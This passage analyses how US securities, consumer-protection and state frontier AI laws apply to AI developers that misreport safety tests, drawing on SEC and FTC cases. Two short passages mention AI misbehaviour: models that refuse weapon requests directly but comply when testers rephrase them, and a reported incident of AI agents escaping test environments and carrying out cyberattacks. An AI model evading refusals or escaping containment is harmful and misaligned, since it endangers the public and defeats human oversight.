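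New York broadened its ban on false or misleading statements by frontier AI developers. The National Law Review reported that the original RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, prohibited only "knowingly" false or misleading statements in documents produced under the act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced that version, copies California's wording and covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar ban in Illinois, with an exception for good faith.

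| Law | State of mind the enforcer must prove | Is an honest but careless error illegal? | Is an honest and careful error illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | No | No |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | Yes | No |
| Securities Act, section 11, for the company issuing the stock | None for statements of fact | Yes | Yes |
| FTC Act, section 5 | None | Yes | Yes |
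| UCL, fraudulent practices | None | Yes | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | No | No |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None, but both exempt statements that were in good faith and reasonable | Yes | No |

### Six statements about testing

The following statements are invented, but each resembles something a developer might say.

"We test rigorously" is usually puffery, because "rigorous" has no agreed threshold. But it does imply that the developer tests its models, so it would be false if the developer had run no tests. Context could also make the claim more specific. If it appeared above a list of twelve dangers, readers might reasonably conclude that the developer had tested for all twelve.

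The claim "An independent lab tested this model" is false if the lab tested an earlier version. An enforcer could prove this by comparing the date of the lab's work with the developer's training records. The developer's best defense would be that the difference between the versions was immaterial. That defense might succeed if the developer had only changed how the model formats its answers, but probably not if it had trained the model on more biology. The FTC could also argue that the developer lacked the evidence it advertised, since it had no independent test of the model it was selling.

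The statement "We found no dangerous capability" is harder to classify if the developer made only weak attempts to find one. A model may refuse a direct request for help with a weapon but comply after testers rephrase the request, give it better tools or train it not to refuse. If the developer tried only the direct request, the statement is literally true. It is probably still a half-truth if a reasonable reader would assume a more serious search, though the two sides could dispute what readers assume. The case that the statement is misleading would be much stronger if the developer's own framework called for better methods, or if an employee had warned that the test was too weak. The developer could avoid most of the problem by describing the methods it tried.

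A correct score can mislead if the developer leaves out runs with worse results. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards five times. They block 99% of attacks in one run and 80% in each of the other four, and the developer reports only the 99%. That score is accurate, but the average is about 84%. Reporting only the best score is a half-truth, and probably a material one for a customer relying on the safeguards. If the other four runs had instead crashed because of a server fault, and the developer had decided in advance to discard such runs, leaving them out would probably mislead nobody.

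"All testing is continuously monitored" is a factual claim about procedure, and a single unmonitored run makes it false. The error would probably be immaterial if monitoring lapsed for ten minutes, but it would probably be material if a whole category of tests went unmonitored. An executive who believed the statement would have a good defense under Rule 10b-5 unless they had been reckless. Under SB 53, if the statement concerned managing catastrophic risk, that belief would not be enough. The developer would also need to show that such a sweeping claim was reasonable, which might be difficult if nobody had asked the engineers whether it was true.

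The promise "We will test every future model before release" is a misstatement if the developer made it intending to break it. A later failure to test does not prove that intent. In private lawsuits, federal securities law also protects many predictions and plans that come with adequate warnings, though not those made in an initial public offering. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but testing future models may not be part of the service a customer is buying.

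A promise to run a safety test is more binding when it is part of a frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking the promise would be a violation even if the developer had made it sincerely. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. If it skips a promised test and later says that it followed the framework, it is making a false statement about its past conduct.

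### Why conclusions are harder to challenge than procedures

Records can usually show whether a lab received a particular version of a model. But any conclusion about whether the model is safe depends on how well the test represents real use, and experts may disagree about that even when they accept every number in the report.

A safety test can produce a reassuring result by chance alone. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 200 uses, on average. A developer that runs 300 independent trials has about a 22% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If it sees none, "we saw no misbehavior in 300 trials" would be true, and "we believe the model rarely misbehaves" might be a reasonable opinion. If a million people then each used the model once, it would misbehave about 5,000 times. Those incidents would show that the model was less safe than the developer thought, but not that the developer had misreported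 the test.

Courts are reluctant to settle scientific disputes. *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013) concerned rival makers of a drug that helps premature babies breathe. One promoted a journal article which concluded that fewer babies died when given its product, and the other sued under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. A federal appeals court held that a conclusion about a disputed scientific question is not grounds for such a suit if the data are genuine and the article accurately describes the data and methods. The ruling does not bind the FTC or settle how courts will read the frontier AI laws, but an AI developer could make the same argument.

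The FTC's substantiation rule partly avoids the difficulty, because the agency can ask what evidence the developer had instead of proving that the model is dangerous. This works well if the developer had run no relevant test. If it had run a plausible test that some experts consider too weak, the two sides would still dispute how much evidence was reasonable.

Anthropic's report on the simulated influence campaign contains both a judgment and factual claims. An official would struggle to disprove Anthropic's judgment that the result was inconclusive, but could use the records to check whether the test used simulated people and what score the model received.

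## Securities enforcement against false claims about AI

Since March 2024 the SEC has brought a series of cases against companies and executives for false claims about AI. Most concern AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a firm's use of AI or its AI's abilities. The SEC could act without anyone having been physically injured. A case about a misreported safety evaluation would extend this enforcement to a new area, although some of the same provisions would apply.

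### Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia, a Toronto firm, used algorithms to manage ordinary people's investments. From 2019, it claimed to improve those algorithms by applying machine learning to its clients' data, such as banking and social media records. When the SEC (2024) announced its case against Delphia, it quoted the firm's claim that this data made its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". Delphia collected some client data but never used it in its algorithms.

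SEC staff came across the claims while examining Delphia. In July 2021 the firm admitted to them that it had not used client data and had no algorithm for doing so. It corrected its official brochure the next month and hired two outside compliance consultancies. But according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), Delphia kept repeating the claim in emails, press releases and social media posts until August 2023. The SEC blamed this on the firm's lack of a clear process for reviewing advertisements.

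Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, ran a website that recommended investments. In 2023 it advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" that it did not have, and called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024) reports that the firm also advertised its models as "outperforming IMF [International Monetary Fund] forecasts by 34%". The firm did not explain what the 34% measured and had no records to support the figure. An AI developer that called a model "34% safer" without naming the test would be making a similar claim.

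The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act. Section 206(2) forbids advisers to deceive clients or prospective clients, and section 206(4) lets the SEC write rules against particular deceptive practices. One such rule, the Marketing Rule, bans untrue statements of material fact in advertisements and requires advisers to be able to substantiate their material claims. Wallace (2024) explains in *'AI washing' meets marketing rule, as SEC fines two advisers* that if an adviser cannot produce the evidence, examiners presume it had no reasonable basis for the claim. The SEC therefore did not have to search for an earlier AI financial advisor to show that Global Predictions had broken the rule. Both firms had also failed to adopt adequate written policies for preventing such violations.

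The SEC did not have to prove intent or show that any client had lost money. *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for “AI Washing”* (Latham & Watkins, 2024) notes that negligence can be enough under section 206(2). In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can act against a deceptive adviser without showing actual injury to clients. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay civil penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, respectively.

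The cases against Delphia and Global Predictions concerned whether the firms used AI as they claimed, not whether the AI was safe. According to Latham & Watkins, the SEC did not decide whether the promised technology would have counted as AI. It found that Delphia had never built what it described and that Global Predictions could not support its claims. An official could deal with an invented safety test in much the same way, by asking for the records.

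However, the Advisers Act applies to investment advisers, so the SEC would need to use other provisions against most AI developers. It would also need another way to discover false claims, because it regularly examines advisory firms but has no similar program for inspecting AI developers' safety tests.

### Misleading performance figures

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5 apply to anyone who deceives investors in the sale of securities, not only to advisers. The SEC used section 17(a)(2) against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto told investors that its system completed at least 95% of orders without "intervention". The settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), explains that Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. With the first version of Presto's own technology, workers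 in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version needed them for about 70% of orders.

An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by reporting that its safeguards blocked 95% of attacks, without mentioning that human reviewers caught most of them. Presto's figure was also selective. When the company finally explained its definition in December 2023, it disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and only some had reached 95%.

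In January 2023 one of Presto's executives complained that the company was boasting to investors about accuracy when the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Although executives had discussed the problem, the SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence.

Presto's earlier units used another company's technology, and Presto published that company's performance figures without checking them or telling investors where they came from. A developer that repeats an outside laboratory's results without learning how the laboratory obtained them could face similar enforcement.

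To show that the statements were material, the SEC relied partly on a stock analyst who had not known how many orders humans handled and would have considered that number in rating the stock. Similar evidence could help in a case about safety testing because it can show materiality without a fall in the share price.

Presto raised about $59 million in two private offerings while misleading investors. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) attributes the lack of a fine to Presto's poor financial condition and its cooperation. A company's inability to pay can limit even a modest act-based fine.

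Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes a case even closer to an invented evaluation. Kubient sold AI software to detect fake views of online ads. It claimed in its IPO documents that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case centered on accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

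### A private company and its founder

In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human involvement. Nate in fact relied largely on contract workers to enter orders by hand. Prosecutors also obtained an indictment (Morris, 2025).

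Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Quinn Emanuel describes the government's allegations that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and had investors' orders processed first so that they would appear seamless. An AI developer could similarly rig an outside evaluation by giving testers a specially prepared version of its model. Records of who could see the results and which requests received special treatment would then matter as much as the published score.

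Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of settling. When a company settles, it agrees to terms without a court testing the SEC's legal theory. A trial could test how much Saniger knew and whether investors cared how the app worked.

Nate never listed its shares on a stock exchange. Nisli (2026) points out that the main antifraud provisions do not distinguish between public and private companies. An AI developer that gives a venture capital firm a false test report can therefore face an SEC lawsuit years before it goes public.

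### Fewer cases and a focus on investor harm

The SEC continued to bring AI cases in 2026. In August it filed settled charges against GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors to build a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company projected annual revenue of as much as $250 million and advertised a waitlist of customers that did not exist. The SEC alleged only negligence. The founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000, plus interest, subject to court approval.

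But the agency is bringing fewer cases overall. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives totals of 456 for the previous year and 583 for the year before, so the number fell by 40% in two years. The SEC lost hundreds of enforcement employees over a similar period, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

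SEC leaders do not measure success by the number of cases, and WilmerHale expects the agency's AI tools to speed up its investigations. But the SEC obtained orders for only $343 million in civil penalties across all industries in fiscal 2026. In the earlier example, where a developer gains $1 billion from a lie and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would need to be $5 billion, almost fifteen times that total.

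Which cases the SEC brings may matter more than how many. David Woodcock became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026 and promised to protect investors and markets from "real harm", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Enforcement Director David Woodcock Outlines Enforcement Priorities* (2026). In its annual results, the SEC also emphasized the severity of misconduct and the "magnitude of investor harm". The SEC can punish a false safety report that has not yet cost investors anything, but such a report would probably rank low on those criteria. However, McGuireWoods reports that senior enforcement officials cited AI washing by a private start-up as an example of the misconduct they pursue.

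*US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures amid investors' fears of an AI bubble. Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement chief, said that the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of material information. The interview with Woodcock did not identify any company under examination, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported Woodcock as saying that SEC lawyers are looking for scams that use AI and for companies that fail to disclose their use of it properly. A false claim about a safety evaluation could fall within the SEC's general concern with accuracy, but Woodcock's reported examples do not suggest that it is a priority.

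### SolarWinds and statements about security

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, is a closer comparison with AI safety. Hackers linked to Russia compromised a SolarWinds product that government agencies used, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, alleging that they had concealed the company's security weaknesses from investors before and after the attack.

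In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims that the company's securities filings were false. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024) reports that he also rejected claims over its blog posts, press releases and podcasts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) explains that one fraud claim survived, over a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described practices such as its password policy and access controls. The judge found that the SEC had adequately alleged that this statement was materially misleading.

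The ruling suggests that a system card could support a securities claim even though the developer does not file it with the SEC. SolarWinds wrote its Security Statement mainly for customers, but investors could read it too. A system card describing how a developer tests its models has the same two audiences. Specific statements about procedure would also be easier to challenge than a podcast guest's general assurances that the company takes safety seriously.

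The SEC would still need evidence of fault. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* describes the surviving fraud theories as generally requiring scienter, so employees' messages about the weaknesses were important to the case. If an AI developer's employees had never discussed a test's flaws, the SEC might have to rely on a negligence provision.

Insurance Journal's *SolarWinds Beats Most of SEC Lawsuit Over Russia-Linked Cyberattack* (2024) reported that SolarWinds called the remaining claim "factually inaccurate". The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no jury decided whether the company was right. The 2024 ruling remains useful to lawyers, but other judges do not have to follow it. It also came before the SEC had to prove its allegations, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true.

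The SEC's claim did not legally depend on the hackers' success, because a false description of password controls could have misled investors even if nobody had broken in. But the SEC sued only after a serious attack, so the case against SolarWinds is weak evidence that securities enforcement will catch false security claims before harm occurs.

### Vale and dam-safety audits

The same problem arose with Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose shares trade in New York. Vale told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in assessing dam safety and that all of its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued in April 2022, alleging that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates.

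A dam audit, like a safety evaluation of an AI model, can give outsiders confidence in something they cannot easily inspect themselves. If the SEC's allegations were true, Vale's statements were misleading when it published them, so in principle the SEC could have sued while the dam was still standing. A lawsuit then might also have drawn attention to the danger.

Instead, the SEC sued more than three years after the collapse. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, including a $25 million civil penalty. It had already agreed, in a settlement with Brazilian authorities, to pay roughly $7 billion to repair and compensate for the damage. Vale could afford both payments, but an AI developer responsible for a much larger catastrophe might no longer exist by the time the SEC sued.

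### How a public offering changes a developer's exposure

Anthropic's registration statement became public in October 2026. A registered offering would subject the company to a stricter part of securities law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who buy shares in a registered offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect. The company can be liable even for an honest and careful mistake of fact.

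Investors can also sue the company's directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the offering. These defendants can generally escape liability by showing they made a reasonable investigation, so if the document describes how Anthropic tests its models, the banks have a reason to ask for the supporting records before they sell the shares. Reviewing those records could expose a misstatement earlier than an SEC investigation would, although a bank's lawyers may not be able to judge whether a test was any good.

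Section 11 applies only to the registration statement, so investors misled by a system card would more likely sue under Rule 10b-5. They would have to prove scienter and show that they relied on the misstatement and lost money because of it.

Private suits under either provision require investor losses. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how the promise of AI pushes up share prices, which fall when the benefits don't appear. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each after falsely stating in its registration statement that outside experts tested every model. When a journalist reveals the truth, the price drops to $80 and investors sue. Under section 11 they could recover up to $20 a share, or $2 billion in total. The developer could reduce that amount by proving that part of the drop had another cause, such as a general fall in technology stocks. If the price stayed at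 or above $100, investors would recover nothing for the same false statement.

A private securities suit is therefore a harm-based sanction, but the harm is financial and can occur long before any physical accident, as soon as investors learn that the developer misreported its tests. If they learn this only because the model has caused a catastrophe, the developer may be bankrupt. In that case, American bankruptcy law ranks shareholders' claims over their stock purchases behind those of ordinary creditors, including accident victims.

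The SEC can act before investors lose money. It can also penalize a public company for failing to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures for getting accurate information to the people who prepare its SEC filings. Presto had no established process for drafting or checking its filings, and the SEC treated this as a separate violation. A public AI developer would presumably need a way for its testing staff to report a failed evaluation to the people who prepare its filings.

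Registration statements must also describe the main risks to the business, as Anthropic does when it warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Such warnings can protect a company against accusations of concealing a risk. In the SolarWinds case, for instance, the judge found the company's general warning about cyberattacks adequate.

A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue claims that Facebook had warned of possible misuse of users' data when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. Likewise, an AI developer might mislead investors by warning that its safety tests "may become less reliable" when its researchers have concluded that they already have.

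A company can reduce its legal exposure by accurately warning investors about a danger, even if it does nothing to reduce the danger itself. Anthropic, for example, lists human extinction among its risk factors. Investors who read that warning can decide not to buy the shares, but securities law does not require the company to make extinction less likely.

### Dangers that fall on outsiders

Securities law protects people as investors, so a danger to others counts only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its likely magnitude in light of the company's overall activity. A catastrophe can do enormous harm to the public but limited harm to shareholders, who cannot lose more than they invested.

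In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion in assets falsely claims to have taken a precaution against a $2 trillion catastrophe, which adds $10 billion to society's expected losses. If the company's shares are also worth $100 billion, the expected loss to shareholders is only $0.5 billion, or 0.5% of the value of their shares. A court that considered only this loss might find the lie immaterial. It would reach the same result for a $20 trillion catastrophe, because shareholders still could not lose more than $100 billion. The judgment-proof problem can therefore weaken enforcement when a court decides whether a lie is material, before it considers the size of the penalty.

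Investors would often have other reasons to care about a failed safety test, which might delay a profitable release, drive away customers or prompt a government investigation. Lying about the test would then conceal a threat to revenue, and the SEC could pursue the lie without estimating the financial cost of a catastrophe. But that argument would be much weaker if customers and regulators were unlikely to react, however dangerous the model was to the public.

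The SEC charged the former chief executive of Stimwave, a medical device company, with defrauding investors of about $41 million. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the SEC's complaint, one component that doctors implanted in patients was a nonfunctioning piece of plastic. Because the SEC pursues investors' losses, patients who wanted compensation for the implant had to rely on other laws.

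## The Federal Trade Commission and claims about AI performance

The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, even if the company has no outside investors. It counts businesses and public bodies as customers, so a false safety claim in a sales pitch to a school district can be as illegal as one on a chatbot's home page. Since 2024 the agency has brought several cases against companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. In one, it also alleged that the company had misdescribed a test.

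### From investigation to order

An FTC case usually begins with a private investigation. Lawyers in the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. These demands would be useful in a case about a safety evaluation, because the developer usually holds the test records.

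If the lawyers conclude that a company has broken the law, they normally show it a draft complaint and negotiate. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, describes this step. The commissioners then vote on the complaint. They need only a "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law and that a case would serve the public interest, so a complaint contains allegations, not findings.

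Most companies settle. In an administrative case, which the FTC brings before its own judge, the public has 30 days to comment on a settlement before the commissioners decide whether to make it final. A company that contests the case gets a hearing and can appeal, first to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also sue in a federal district court, where a judge must approve any settlement.

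Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Deception has no separate injury requirement, because the FTC treats a material deception as an injury in itself. The FTC does not have to find a customer who believed the claim or lost money.

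Voluntarily stopping an advertising campaign is no defense to liability, as Fair, an FTC lawyer, explained in a 2019 outline of advertising law. A developer that quietly corrected a misleading safety page after a journalist called could still be liable for the original version.

### Evolv's "independent" test

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and schools make up about half of its business. In November 2024 the FTC sued, alleging that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

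The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), written before Ferguson became the FTC's chair, summarizes the second charge. Evolv had advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped the center design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

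NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares two reports on a 2021 test of Evolv's weapons scanner at an Ohio stadium. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner performed relatively well. It withheld a 52-page report, which became public only because someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. According to the longer report, the scanner detected just 58% of knives.

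An AI developer could mislead customers in the same way if it called an outside safety evaluation independent and hid help it had given the evaluator that reasonable customers would want to know about. The help itself is not deceptive, since outside testers often need it to get access to a model. This charge against Evolv depended on how the company and the center had produced the report, so the FTC could in principle have brought it even if the scanners had never missed a weapon.

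The FTC sued two years after the stabbing. As with SolarWinds and Vale, it is hard to know whether the regulator would have investigated if the product had never failed in public.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order, which a judge signed that December. The order covers claims about ten subjects, including "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv may make such claims only if they are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

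A similar order would be harder to apply to a frontier developer, because researchers have not settled how much safety testing is enough. If a court read the standard strictly, the developer could claim very little about its model's safety. If the court accepted whatever most developers do, the order would add little to current practice.

The order also gave certain schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had seen how well the scanners worked. For ten years Evolv must keep records of its advertisements and customer complaints, and the FTC can demand documents, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. These terms make the FTC more likely to discover a second false claim. Evolv did not have to pay anything, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*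 (2024) quotes the company saying it was pleased about that.

### Claims of zero bias and 98% accuracy

IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In its December 2024 complaint, the FTC compared these claims with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory to which the company had submitted its algorithms. The algorithms had different error rates by sex and region of birth and were not among the top performers. NIST had published the results on its website, so a customer could have made the same comparison, but outsiders can rarely check a frontier developer's safety claims this way.

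Other claims were harder for outsiders to check. According to the FTC, IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the software. A developer that advertised its safeguards as impossible to jailbreak would be making a similar claim.

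In a statement on the case, Ferguson observed that people define "bias" in competing ways. IntelliVision had not chosen a definition, so in Ferguson's view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. Similarly, "aligned" might mean that a model follows instructions, or that it does not secretly pursue goals of its own. By Ferguson's reasoning, a developer that advertised an "aligned" model without defining the word would need evidence for both meanings.

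An FTC order bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy or lack of bias unless the company relies on "competent and reliable testing". The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text, about as good as a coin toss. Workado had claimed that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. Workado paid no fine, but the final order bars it from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence,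 and requires it to keep that evidence and email customers about the case.

A developer can mislead customers by advertising a safety score more broadly than the test supports. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 53% in other languages. Advertising the 98% without saying that it applies only to English would probably mislead customers who use other languages.

In the IntelliVision and Workado cases, the FTC did not allege that a faulty result had physically injured anyone, so these cases are better evidence than Evolv that the agency can act before an accident. But both companies had made numerical or absolute claims that ordinary accuracy tests could contradict, which is not true of most conclusions about catastrophic risk.

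### Rytr and the change in policy

The FTC has since abandoned its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, among many other things. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool would help users deceive shoppers by producing detailed reviews containing facts the users had never supplied. The commissioners voted 3–2 for the complaint, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. The settlement required Rytr to stop offering any service for generating reviews.

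In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, with Ferguson as chair, the agency set aside the Rytr order, which had been in force for about a year. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the FTC Act's requirements and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

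The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to lie, not of lying about how well its own tool worked. Ferguson objected to punishing a company for how its customers might misuse its product. A developer that misreports its own tests could not make that argument. Ferguson and Holyoak supported the complaint against Evolv, and the FTC brought the Workado case under Ferguson's leadership. The agency has become less willing to hold AI companies responsible for their customers' lies, but it has continued to pursue false claims about performance.

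Still, the reversal shows that later commissioners can cancel an order. A developer that expects friendlier commissioners in a few years has less to fear from a 20-year order, especially if the order is strict enough to be called a burden on innovation.

### Why a first deception is cheap

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. For many years, it could often make companies repay what they had gained by using section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a federal court issue a "permanent injunction". A lower court used that section to order a payday lender that had misled borrowers to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments, only orders against present or future violations.

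Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that letting schools cancel their multi-year contracts with Evolv was in effect a refund, which the *AMG Capital* ruling does not allow. Ferguson replied that the order returned no money that schools had already paid, and only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception. But he agreed that this was on "the very edge" of the FTC's authority. A right to cancel would cost a developer little if its customers paid monthly and could already leave, but it could cost much more if large businesses had signed long contracts.

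The FTC still has several ways to obtain money, though each has conditions.

| Route | Main condition | What the FTC can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Section 19, after an administrative order | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds, damages or cancellation of contracts |
| Breach of an FTC rule | For a penalty, the company knew or should have known that the rule prohibited the conduct | Civil penalties, and refunds under section 19 |
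| Breach of a final administrative order | The company violated the order's terms | Civil penalties |
| Penalty offense | The company knew that the FTC had already condemned the practice in a contested case | Civil penalties |

Section 19 can be slow, because the FTC has to win an administrative order before it asks a court for refunds. Figgie, for example, sold heat detectors as reliable protection against house fires. The FTC issued its order in 1986, and a federal appeals court upheld refunds in 1993. The court allowed customers a full refund even though the detectors had some use, because Figgie had deceived them into buying. An AI developer could therefore owe refunds for a useful model that it sold with a false safety claim, but perhaps not until years after it replaced the model.

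The FTC can use the penalty offense route against a company that is not under an earlier order. In 2023 it notified almost 700 companies that it had found unsubstantiated product claims to be illegal. A company that knowingly makes such a claim after receiving a notice can face a penalty for its first offense. The FTC could send similar notices to frontier developers, but it would have to rely on older contested cases about other products. Settlements do not count for this purpose, and Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado all settled.

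Companies sometimes agree to pay when they settle. The FTC said DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. But most civil penalties come after a company breaches an order or rule. When the FTC announced the IntelliVision settlement, the maximum penalty for breaching an administrative order was $51,744 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. A court issued Evolv's order, so breaching it could put the company in contempt.

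In the earlier condition qF ≥ g, the penalty F for a first deception may be almost zero. Suppose legal fees, lost customers and the burden of an order would cost a developer $50 million. A lie that gained it $1 billion would still be profitable, even if discovery were certain. The order makes the next lie more expensive, which could influence a developer that releases several models a year but would do little to deter one that needed to mislead customers only once.

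### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that early reports did not identify what specific conduct the FTC was examining.

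The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the demands cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The demands cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC's lawyers can use these records to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Curi reports that the FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

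The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as under investigation. Bot Mutiny, summarizing CBS News, lists it among the organizations the FTC plans to ask for information. According to Curi, the demands to outside AI organizations would come later.

METR's exact role affects what the FTC can do. The agency can demand evidence from almost anyone, but the FTC Act generally does not let it charge a genuine nonprofit with deception. The FTC could still use METR's records in a case against a developer, for example to show which version of a model METR tested and whether the developer asked for changes to METR's report.

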